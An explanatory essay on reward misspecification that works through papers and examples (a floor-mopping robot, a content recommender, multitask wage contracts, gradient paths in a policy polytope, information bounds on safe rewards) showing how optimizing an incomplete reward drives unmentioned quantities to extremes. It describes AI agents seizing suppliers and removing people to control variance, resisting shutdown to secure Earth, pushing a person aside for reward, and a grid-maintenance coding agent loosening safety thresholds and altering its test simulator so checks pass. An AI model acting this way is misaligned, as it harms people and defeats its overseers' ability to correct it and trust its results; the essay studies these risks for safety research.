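*Consequences of Misaligned AI* illustrates this with a content recommendation system. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer rewards ad revenue and engagement quality but leaves out diversity and well-being.

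In the paper, the system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives high diversity and well-being. The paper gives no starting numbers, but (1, 1, 7, 7) fits the description and uses the whole budget, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. In this example, the designed reward is the sum of the first two attributes, and the system raises them together while lowering the other two equally. All lower bounds stay at zero.

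| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Designed reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises to 20, the highest possible on this budget, then falls below its starting point. The sensitivity of each attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, a small unit of budget adds 0.5 points of utility when the system spends it on revenue and only 0.07 when it spends it on well-being, so moving budget to revenue raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the two sensitivities are equal, and moving more budget to revenue after that lowers utility.

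The trade-off is worst in the last step, where the designed reward rises by about 0.14 and utility falls by about 1.86, about thirteen times as much. A designer who watched only the first half of the run would have seen both rise.

The paper presents this example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but strictly it does not. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, and well-being of −5 would use as much of the budget as well-being of +5. The system would gain nothing by pushing well-being below zero, even if it could, so although utility declines after its peak, it never falls below 14.1.

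In one of Neth's examples, the loss can be unlimited. A person cares about happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If only happiness is rewarded and beauty can't go below zero, the optimizer sets beauty to zero, and happiness and utility are both about 4.25. If beauty can go as low as −100, the optimizer lowers it to −100, which raises happiness by only about 0.07, to 4.32, and reduces utility to about −96.

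### How much the second theorem proves

Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of why maximizing a proxy goes wrong. One is that the theorem needs a sufficiently low lower bound, and real bounds may not be low enough. In the example with happiness and beauty, where beauty cannot fall below zero, the optimizer destroys all the beauty whether it starts at (3, 3) or (2, 2). Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 in the first case but rises from 4 to 4.25 in the second, because the lower bound limits the loss of beauty.

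The same goes for the floor. If the pump's maximum flow is 3, the robot runs it at 3 and the owner gets 115 points an hour, only 5 fewer than at the best setting. Whether an extreme value is a disaster depends on how far away the limit is. A robot with more ways of acting will usually have more distant limits, which is one reason to expect the same omission to do more harm in a more capable robot.

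Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. If utility can't fall below some level, then every feasible state is at or above that level, and the feasible states extend without limit when the lower bounds are ignored. Such a limit on utility doesn't stop the optimizer, though. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The resulting utility function violates compactness, but it keeps the states in the same order, so the optimizer still ends in the same bad corner.

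This second objection seems right. Compactness is needed to show that losses can be arbitrarily large, but a much weaker condition is enough to show that the designer ends up with less than she could have had. Neth proposes a condition called Balance, which requires every feasible state with the highest true utility to keep at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. If Balance holds, a robot that drives all the unmentioned attributes to their minimums can't end in any of those states. This follows from Theorem 1 and doesn't require Theorem 2. In the recommender example, the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), so a system that leaves diversity and well-being at zero misses it.

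Mentioning every attribute in the reward doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies rewards that rise with every attribute the designer cares about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In its example, a restaurant's AI agent is rewarded for both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Some such rewards are highest when the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

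Their theorem covers any bounded set of feasible states. For any state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, some reward that rises with every attribute has its maximum there, however little the designer values that state. The flat charge for water was a simple case. At 19 points a unit, the reward includes water, but the robot still runs at full flow. Cross and colleagues prove only that such rewards exist and don't estimate how often a designer would write one. Omitting an attribute is a more reliable way to reach the extreme, because under Theorem 1 every reward that omits one leads there if the robot settles.

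### Paying workers for what can be measured

Economists reached a similar result in the study of wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay someone when only some parts of the job can be measured. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication for the basic skills on the test, and argued for a fixed wage instead.

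In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a private cost that depends on all the efforts together. The employer cannot see the efforts, only a noisy measure of some of them, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only task 1. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus is

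α = (B₁ − B₂ × c₁₂/c₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. The c terms are second derivatives of the worker's private cost, and c₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, as when both tasks use the same working hours. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

For a worker who doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the denominator is 1. Suppose extra teaching of basic skills is worth 10, extra teaching of creative thinking is worth 12, and c₁₂/c₂₂ is 0.5. The best bonus is then 10 − 6 = 4, well below the 10 that the measured effort is worth. If c₁₂/c₂₂ is 0.9, the best bonus is −0.8, so the school should pay teachers slightly less for higher scores. The harm from strong incentives therefore comes from the effort that the bonus draws away from the unmeasured task,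 not from noise or risk.

In one case, the best bonus for finishing on time is exactly zero. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job is finished on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor puts no effort into the unmeasured part. How unpleasant the contractor finds the work depends only on the total hours, and contractors don't mind working up to a certain number of hours, so they will work that long without a bonus.

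With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't care how those hours are divided and is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, the contractor earns more for each hour moved from detail to speed, and moving it takes no extra effort. The contractor therefore moves all of them, and the job is worth nothing. A penalty for finishing on time also fails, because the contractor then puts no effort into speed and works fewer hours in total. The fixed wage is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

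This is the same exchange as in the proof of Theorem 1, with hours as the shared budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time while commercial building contracts often do, since commercial buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledge that the difference may also arise because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void such a clause.

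Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar pattern in fast food. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who ran down the store to raise this month's sales would bear the loss in its value, but a salaried manager would not, so giving the manager a sales bonus would be riskier for the company. The evidence fits their model, but they took it from other people's studies and did not design a test.

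The economists' remedy, a fixed wage, is hard to apply to a robot. It works for the contractor because contractors will do some work anyway and will follow the homeowner's wishes when they lose nothing by it. A robot that only maximizes its reward has no such goodwill. Its equivalent of a fixed wage is a constant reward, which gives every policy the same score and so gives the robot no reason to mop.

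In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems that have partly absorbed their designer's real goals. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and an evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's goals, drives the agent's behaviour. If a dimension has weight w in the designer's goals and weight r in the evaluation, the agent acts as if the weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. When the evaluation leaves a dimension out, r is 0 and the weight falls to (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into such a dimension than the designer would want, and that it usually puts in less.

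How much less effort the neglected dimension gets depends on the returns to effort. If two dimensions are equally important, the evaluation covers only one of them with a weight of 1, and λ = 0.8, the agent acts as if the weights were 1 and 0.2. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the first bit of effort is extremely productive, so the neglected dimension still gets about 4 percent of the budget, compared with half under equal weights. If quality grows with the logarithm of 1 plus effort and the budget is 3 units, the neglected dimension gets nothing, because the first bit of effort there is worth 0.2 per unit to the agent, while the last bit on the evaluated dimension is still worth 0.25. As λ approaches 1, the agent's weight on the neglected dimension approaches zero, and so does its effort there under either curve.

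## When unmentioned quantities stay moderate

In the original floor example, each extra unit of water earns the robot 20 points, up to the pump's limit of 10. With small changes to the example, the robot stops short of that limit or has no reason to choose one value over another.

### Three variants of the floor example

Suppose the robot carries a lamp that can shine in any colour. The colour doesn't affect how much area the robot cleans, so every colour earns the same designed reward. The robot may keep the factory setting, or stay with whatever colour it showed early in training. Shah and colleagues include an extreme case, in which a robot among apple trees receives a designed reward of zero whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, so the robot's behaviour is arbitrary.

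The lamp's brightness, by contrast, can affect the reward through the battery. A dimmer lamp uses less charge, and if the saved charge lets the robot clean for a few seconds longer, a robot that can navigate in the dark will switch the lamp off. It will do so even if the extra cleaning adds only a thousandth of a point, provided the options are otherwise tied.

Water may also stop helping at some point. Suppose cleaning improves only up to a flow of 5, so the designed reward climbs to 200 and stays there. Or suppose too much water makes the wheels slip, and the robot cleans 100 + 20w − 2.5w² square metres an hour, which is highest at w = 4.

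| Flow | Designed reward if cleaning saturates at 5 | Designed reward if the wheels slip | Water damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 | 130 | 20 |
| 4 | 180 | 140 | 80 |
| 5 | 200 | 137.5 | 125 |
| 7 | 200 | 117.5 | 245 |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 500 |

With saturation, every flow from 5 to 10 gets the same score, so the robot's choice depends on how its program breaks ties. If the program tries the settings in rising order and switches only when it finds a higher score, it settles on 5, and the owner gets 75 points an hour after subtracting damage. If it works down from 10 instead, it stays at 10, and the owner gets −300. If it picks at random among the tied flows, the owner gets about −92 on average.

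With slipping wheels, the robot chooses a flow of 4, which is well inside the pump's range but three times the owner's best setting of about 1.3. The intended reward is 60 at a flow of 4 and about 113 at the owner's best setting. The designed reward is almost flat near its peak, so lowering the flow slightly would reduce it very little. Going from 4 to 3 would lose 2.5 points of cleaning and prevent 35 points of damage to the owner. The robot doesn't lower the flow because its reward leaves out the damage.

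Neither variant contradicts Theorem 1 of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which assumes that lowering an unmentioned attribute always frees something the robot can turn into reward. In these variants, harming the floor stops adding area once the flow reaches 5 or 4.

The peak comes from the wheels, though, not from anything the designer did. If the owner fits tyres that grip better and the formula becomes 100 + 20w − w², the best flow moves from 4 to 10, the pump's limit, even though the reward hasn't changed. Fixing a weakness in the equipment can therefore send a quantity to an extreme if that weakness was keeping it moderate.

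### Driven and drifting quantities

Optimization drives a quantity if holding it at a moderate value would lower the robot's highest attainable reward. Otherwise the quantity drifts, meaning that habit, chance or the rest of the world determines its value. In the original example, holding floor damage at 20 points an hour would cut the robot's best score from 300 to 140, so optimization drives the damage. Holding the lamp at green wouldn't lower the best score, so the lamp's color drifts. With saturation, optimization drives the damage up to 125 points, and above that the damage drifts.

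Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a narrower test. They draw a situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and ask when an agent has an incentive to control some variable X to get reward. They prove that such an incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through X to the reward. The graph can rule out the incentive, but it can't show how strong one is.

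In the diagram of the floor example, arrows run from water flow to area cleaned and to damage, but no arrow runs from damage to the reward. By this test the robot has no incentive to control the damage, although it causes as much as the pump allows. If the owner waterproofed the boards, the robot would run at the same flow and still score 300 points. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude such side effects from their definition, even those that every optimal policy produces.

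A quantity driven to an extreme can be a means to reward or a by-product of pursuing it, and the difference matters when choosing a remedy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary maximizer pushes the person in and takes the short path. The person's position is a means because changing it clears the way to the larger reward.

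The proposed remedy is to train the agent on a score calculated as if the person were still standing on the path, whatever the agent does. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that took a random action 10 percent of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. They compared the agents using a reward that subtracts 11 points for pushing. The ordinary maximizer scores −1. The agent with the remedy scores 1 without random moves and 0.9 with them, so in this example accidents lower the score far less than deliberate pushing does.

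The same remedy would not protect the floor. Scoring the robot as if the boards were undamaged leaves its reward at 100 + 20w, because the calculation never included damage.

### When drift still does harm

Removing the incentive to influence a quantity makes that quantity safe only if it can withstand behaviour that isn't aimed at it. Farquhar and colleagues call such a quantity stable, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while influences pull them in many directions. Nobody can prove in advance that a quantity is stable, but one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour is enough to show that it isn't.

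User preferences turned out to be unstable in one of their own experiments. They used a simulation, built by other researchers, in which neural networks recommend articles to ten types of user and earn a point for each click. To remove the networks' incentive to change what users like, they scored the networks as if preferences had stayed at their starting values, or had evolved in some other way that the networks couldn't influence. Across 100 runs, preferences changed less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. But they still changed, and they changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

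The simulation assumes that users become more interested in whatever they see, so any recommender will shift their tastes. An accurate one shifts them faster because it keeps showing the same favourite topics. This extra shift, beyond the drift that random recommendations also cause, is a by-product of earning clicks. The simulation can't show how large the effect is in real people, because the strength with which exposure changes interest is a chosen parameter.

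Drift also tends to do more harm where people have already adjusted a quantity to suit themselves, which is why Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average. In the original floor example, the owner's best flow is 2, and drifting one unit in either direction loses the owner 5 points. From a flow of 7, drifting down to 6 would gain the owner 45 points, and drifting up to 8 would lose 55.

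A single random step can cause harm if some values are disastrous. A cleaning robot has to experiment with ways of mopping to learn, but Amodei and colleagues point out that it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The lamp's colour can drift for years without hurting anyone, unless the building uses red lights to signal a fire.

### Asking for 15 instead of as many as possible

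A designer might hope to keep unmentioned variables from going to extremes by setting a modest target. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers this idea in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, where he doubts that Russell's sentence about unconstrained variables is obviously true. He imagines an AI that can make 10 widgets in the conventional way, 15 by working efficiently, 30 with new methods, 10,000 by dominating the industry, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. An AI that maximizes widgets gains most from the last option. One that has to make 15 could apparently just work efficiently and leave everything else alone.

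Armstrong then shows why a target isn't enough. Let v be the number of widgets, and let the reward be −(v − 15)², which is highest at exactly 15. Production varies by chance, so the AI maximizes an expected value:

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The last term is zero as long as output averages 15, which an ordinary factory can manage, so only the variance remains. If output has a standard deviation of 3, the factory scores −9. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 brings the score to −0.01, a gain of about 9 points. Armstrong suggests that a powerful AI might pursue this gain by building excess capacity, taking over its suppliers and removing people who could interfere. Any reward that peaks at 15, quadratic or not, penalizes spread around 15.

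Whether 9 points are worth such drastic control depends on the alternatives. A store of spare widgets might cut the standard deviation from 3 to 1, which gains 8 of the 9 points. Taking over the suppliers would then add only 0.99. The takeover could also lead people to shut the factory down, making output zero and the score −225. It therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of a shutdown is below about 0.44 percent, or about 4 percent without the spare widgets.

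So a modest target restrains an AI that might well lose a fight over its suppliers, but not one that is almost certain to win, unless the takeover itself reduces its reward. A one-point penalty for interfering with suppliers would cancel the gain of 0.99, but the designer would have to think of adding it.

Armstrong also mentions a target range, such as 20 to 30 widgets. Suppose the AI gets 1 point for any output in that range and nothing otherwise, and that output follows a bell curve centred on 25. With a standard deviation of 3, output falls outside the range nearly 10 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, it does so less than once in a million times, so reducing the standard deviation further gains the AI almost nothing.

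A strict maximizer pursues even tiny gains. *Mild optimization*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, which covers AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that gets 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always raises the chance slightly, the AI uses all the energy it can reach.

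The article also considers a rule that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. An AI following this rule may paint one car and stop. But the rule also allows extreme plans, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success passes too. Whether the AI chooses an extreme plan therefore depends as much on how far it searches as on the target.

Uncertainty has the same effect on the robot whose cleaning saturates at a flow of 5. Suppose the water pressure fluctuates, so the actual flow is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the setting. A setting of 5 then earns 190 points on average, and a setting of 6 earns 200. The robot therefore chooses at least 6, and settings from 6 to 10 tie because they all guarantee a flow of at least 5. If the fluctuations instead follow a bell curve, with no limit on their size, no setting guarantees that flow. Each increase in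 the setting then adds a little to the expected reward, so the robot goes to 10.

### Caution in an unknown world

In the widget factory, uncertainty gives the AI a reason to seek control. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that uncertainty can also make an AI cautious. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The post also starts from Russell's sentence, and argues that an optimizer is likely to take unmentioned variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does.

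The post describes a hypothetical, very intelligent agent that maximizes paperclips and could devote the whole solar system to making them. Unknown physics might make this a bad plan, or a distant civilization might notice the power output and destroy the agent. The author expects many intelligent agents in that position to focus on learning and self-preservation, make paperclips only from resources they can spare, and avoid steps they can't undo.

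Commenters replied that learning and self-preservation may require extremes. One argued that building a much better telescope than humans have would take a decent share of Earth's resources, and that the agent would want to be sure people couldn't shut it down in the meantime. The same commenter added that an unbreakable hold on Earth isn't extreme by cosmic standards, and that the agent could establish one without killing anybody, then take its time deciding whether to do anything irreversible.

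The post concedes that caution probably doesn't improve humanity's chances of survival. An AI might store human DNA, or find some other way to restore people later, and so treat eliminating humanity as reversible.

Another commenter objected that Russell's claim follows from optimization theory and that the post hadn't explained why caution would be optimal. The author answered that textbook optimization lets the optimizer set variables to any value, whatever values they had before. In the real world, some states make others unreachable. For example, nobody could restore the Earth if a black hole swallowed it. An agent that doesn't know which steps are irreversible does better to build a model of the world and test it sparingly. The author suspects that extreme values are irreversible more often than moderate ones, but admits that this part of the argument is "handwavy".

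This kind of caution protects the robot's reward. Suppose the floor robot in the original example has 1,000 hours of work ahead of it. A flow of 7 earns 240 points an hour and a flow of 10 earns 300, but full flow might burst the pump at once and end the job. If the chance of a burst is above 20 percent, the robot can expect more points at 7, so uncertainty makes it more moderate, as predicted in the post.

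But the robot is protecting the pump, not the floor. Rot in the floorboards is just as hard to reverse, but it doesn't lower the designed reward, so the robot has no reason to avoid it unless it suspects that a ruined floor will be slower to clean. Even at a flow of 7, the damage to the floor outweighs the benefit of cleaning it.

The robot may also raise the flow to learn. If it knows the pump is safe but doesn't know how well a flow of 10 cleans, an hour's trial may be worthwhile, because a better setting would improve cleaning for the other 999 hours. That hour does 500 points of damage to the floor. The caution argument therefore works best for quantities that the agent thinks it may need later, which may not be the ones people care about.

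### Network weights and trained behaviour

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that classical optimization is a poor guide to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He points out that a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, mostly don't grow to extreme values. In one mathematical model of very wide networks, the average change in a weight tends to zero as the network gets wider. Pope allows for some exceptions. For example, the weights in layers that rescale the network's signals can reach the hundreds in some designs.

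This fact is about weights, while Russell's claim is about quantities in the world. Moderate weights are no evidence that the water flow will be moderate, because a network with small weights can still set a pump to 10. Small changes to weights can also add up. If a million weights each shift by a thousandth in the same direction, and each multiplies an input of 1, their combined output moves by 1,000.

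Pope also argues that training a system hard on a metric doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues it, and this limits Russell's argument. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to minimize its prediction errors on text. Yet Pope writes that if someone asks GPT-3 to choose its own training data, it won't pick the text that is easiest to predict. Similarly, the visual parts of the human brain learn to reduce prediction errors and can influence how people move, but people don't spend their days in dark rooms, where there would be little to predict wrongly.

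The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it. On this view, an agent rewarded for picking up trash may learn to recognize trash and look for it without ever valuing reward.

The extremes claim thus holds only for systems that actually search for reward. A planning program that calculates 100 + 20w for every setting will choose a flow of 10 the first time it runs on the new machine. A controller trained in the old building has only ever run at a flow of 2, and may stay there if nothing inside it compares flows. The owner then gets 120 points an hour, the best possible result.

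That result may not last if training continues on the new machine. Whenever the controller happens to try a higher flow, it earns more reward, and training makes that flow more likely next time. After enough trials, the flow ends up near 10, even if the controller contains no representation of reward, because the training process does the searching.

Pope's examples are weaker evidence about this second kind of search. GPT-3 could not choose its data during training, so training could not strengthen a preference for easy text. People also get hungry and bored, and a dark room does badly on nearly everything else their brains respond to. The examples do support the point that a trained system may not use a new way of scoring highly, at least until training reaches it.

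## How the harm depends on optimization strength and on the detail of the reward

The floor robot's owner benefits at first. As the flow rises from 0 to 2, the designed and intended rewards rise together. Above 2, extra water harms the owner more than it helps. An incomplete reward can therefore be useful if the agent stops in time. How long it stays useful depends on how far the agent searches and how much the reward covers.

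### Climbing inside a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the intended reward can rise first and fall later. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a)

The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. The policy's score is the sum of each η(s, a) multiplied by the reward for taking action a in state s. This sum is linear in η even if water damage grows with the square of the flow, because the squaring is already included in the reward for each action. The argument that linear problems have an optimum at a corner therefore applies to any task with a finite number of states and actions.

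The values of η that policies can produce form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomizes. The corners need not be physically extreme, since "always run at a flow of 2" is as much a corner as "always run at 10". The polytope account explains how further optimization can start to hurt the designer, but not why an unmentioned quantity would go to its limit.

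Suppose the pump has only three settings, 0, 2 and 3. A policy is the shares of time the robot spends at each setting, and the possible policies form a triangle. The robot starts by choosing settings at random and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the designed reward fastest.

| Share of time at flows 0, 2 and 3 | Designed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 133.3 | 111.7 |
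| 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 152 | 117 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 160 | 115 |

At first the robot moves time away from flow 0, mostly to flow 3, and both rewards rise. Once it spends no time at flow 0, it has reached a side of the triangle and can't continue in the same direction, because a share of time can't be negative. It then follows the side, moving time from flow 2 to flow 3. The designed reward keeps rising, but the intended reward falls by 2 points.

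In general, each reward points in a direction within the polytope. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart and the search starts away from the boundary, the intended reward rises until the path meets a boundary. There the path turns, and the intended reward can start to fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the designed reward and a line perpendicular to the boundary. In the pump example, these angles are 33 and 19 degrees.

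The angle between two rewards depends on the environment, because Karwowski and colleagues first remove any part of a reward that is the same for every policy. In the building with the fixed pump, water damage was the same for every policy, so the angle was zero. On a machine with every whole-number setting from 0 to 10, the angle is more than 90 degrees. A robot that starts by choosing settings at random on this machine already uses too much water, and its first improvement in the designed reward makes the owner worse off.

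The path may meet many boundaries. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for the same amount of change in behaviour, the designed reward never rises faster later in the path than it did earlier. As optimization continues, the path therefore turns further from the direction of the designed reward, and the intended reward becomes more likely to fall.

### How often the intended reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 simulations in small artificial worlds to see how common such falls are. Some worlds were grids that an agent had to cross, sometimes along a cliff edge. Others were branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states with random links between them. In each world, they drew two rewards at random and treated one as the intended reward. They then blended the two in different proportions to make ten designed rewards, and trained policies on each with increasing strength.

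In 19.3 percent of the runs, the intended reward rose and then fell. More optimization didn't cause such a fall in the other runs, although the final policy could still score far below the best policy on the intended reward. The percentage depends on the mix of worlds and rewards tested. It also doesn't estimate how often omissions cause harm, because the designed rewards differed from the intended ones at random rather than by leaving out a particular quantity.

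A larger angle between the rewards tended to come with a larger fall, though the angle explained only about 8 percent of the variation. The peak came later when the designed reward was closer to the intended one. Agents that gave less weight to the future had slightly smaller falls. The number of states made no detectable difference, so these experiments give no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger worlds.

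### A rule for stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop training if the designer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between her reward and the intended one. Training should end when the next step would make an angle of more than 90° − θ with the direction of her reward. Equivalently, it should end when her reward is rising, per unit of change in behaviour, at less than sin θ times the rate it would rise if behaviour moved straight along that direction. Past that point, the next step would lower at least one reward within θ of hers, and that reward could be the intended one.

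In the pump example, the path turns by 71 degrees at the side of the triangle. A designer who knows her reward is off by 33 degrees allows turns of up to 57 degrees, so she stops there and the owner keeps 117 points. A designer who thinks her reward is accurate to within 15 degrees allows turns of up to 75 degrees, so she lets training continue and the owner ends with 115.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, where the researchers knew both rewards and could calculate the angle. But it gave up intended reward, from about 10 percent on average in the random worlds to about 44 percent in the cliff worlds. The losses varied widely, and half of the runs in the random worlds lost almost nothing. The rule gives up reward because it has to stop optimization as soon as any candidate for the intended reward would fall, even though most of the candidates would still be rising. Karwowski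 and colleagues recommend it mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

The limit θ is hard to set when the reward leaves something out. The floor designer would have estimated an angle of zero from the tests in the old building. Karwowski and colleagues suggest having experts judge outcomes under the true reward. This would work on the new machine if the experts inspected the boards. If θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

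They also sketch a way to avoid stopping for good. When the rule would halt training, the designer consults a slow but more accurate judge, improves the reward and continues training. If each consultation brings the reward closer to the intended one and the error shrinks towards zero, the process ends at the best policy.

### Small steps with a changing reward

Revising the reward can also help a designer who can never include every attribute at once. In the resource model of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, suppose she can mention only J attributes at a time. She chooses the J with the highest sensitivity, those where one more unit of budget currently adds the most utility, and rewards them exactly as her own utility function would if all the other attributes stayed at their present values. According to Theorem 3, any efficient step that raises this reward also raises her utility if the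 robot stays close enough to where it started.

A step is efficient if no other feasible state does at least as well on the designed reward while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one closer. The robot may still reduce an unmentioned attribute, but only as far as needed to increase a mentioned one. Without this condition, a robot could gain a tiny amount ε of a mentioned attribute while destroying 1/ε of an unmentioned one. Proposition 3 of the paper shows that the best outcome the designer could then guarantee is no change, which she gets by switching the robot off at once.

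Efficient steps help because they move budget from attributes where it adds little utility to attributes where it adds more. This gain is proportional to the step's length. The possible loss from changing sensitivities grows with the square of the length, so a short enough step leaves the designer better off.

For the floor robot, the sensitivity of cleaned area is 2/w and the sensitivity of the floor's condition is 1. When the flow w is below 2, area has the higher sensitivity, so rewarding area alone helps the owner. When w is above 2, the designer should reward the floor's condition instead. She can keep revising the reward at regular intervals as long as the robot moves slowly enough to stay within the safe neighbourhood between revisions and doesn't interfere with her ability to revise it.

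The guarantee can stop applying well before utility reaches its maximum. In the content recommender, revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 1, 3, 3 and 9, which uses the whole budget of 100 and gives a utility of 16. The designer can reward only one attribute and chooses revenue, the most sensitive. If the system takes budget equally from engagement and diversity until all three reach about 2.5, utility rises to about 16.6, out of a possible 20. Revenue is then no more sensitive than engagement or diversity, so the theorem no longer guarantees that raising it will help. If the designer keeps rewarding revenue and the system takes all the budget from engagement and diversity, utility falls to about 13.4.

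Theorem 3 suits a designer who knows what she values but can't put all of it into one formula. To choose the right attributes, she has to compare the sensitivities of everything she cares about, including things she hasn't thought of. The designer in the building with the fixed pump had no reason to include water damage in that comparison. Constantly revising the reward would have helped her only if she had checked the floor each time.

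### How much information a safe reward needs

A designer might try to avoid revision by writing a much more detailed reward at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much detail that would take. They consider rewards that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The intended reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer fixes her reward before the agent learns what is possible in its environment, and the agent then maximizes that reward exactly.

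They compare such an agent with two ignorant ones. An agent with an uninformed policy knows nothing about the environment or the intended reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The average value of the best uninformed policy, V₀, represents the world before anyone deploys a capable AI.

The other ignorant agent knows the environment but maximizes an arbitrary reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues expect the average value of the result to be close to zero, and far below V₀, because the robot is competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

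Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acts at random, it will hardly ever produce a change that the engineers accept. But if it is highly capable and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests, it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, because these account for most outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designer can patch any such fault once she has identified it, but they argue that there are too many to list in advance.

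They call performance catastrophic if its average value is below a safety threshold V†, which can be no higher than V₀. If the threshold equals V₀, even performance only slightly worse than that of the best uninformed policy counts as catastrophic.

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Let q be the baseline, defined as the average value from maximizing an arbitrary reward plus half the standard deviation of that value. Theorem 1 of the paper says that a designed reward whose average performance reaches V† must carry at least this much information about the intended reward, in bits:

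(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Divide all outcomes at random into a million groups, and suppose that only one group is attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, but the agent finds out and picks the outcome in that group with the highest designed reward. For the result to be good on average, her reward has to identify good outcomes across the groups. The bracket gives the information needed per group, and 1/p gives the number of groups.

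### A bound of 0.3 megabytes

Take a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. The bracket is then

0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. A designer could easily supply a file of that size. Collecting the same information through yes-or-no questions would take more work, because each answer provides at most one bit, but collecting 2.3 million answers is also feasible.

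Supplying this much doesn't make the reward safe. The theorem only rules out safety below the bound. But a bound this low doesn't support the conclusion that a safe reward is practically impossible to write, so the conclusion depends on much more extreme inputs:

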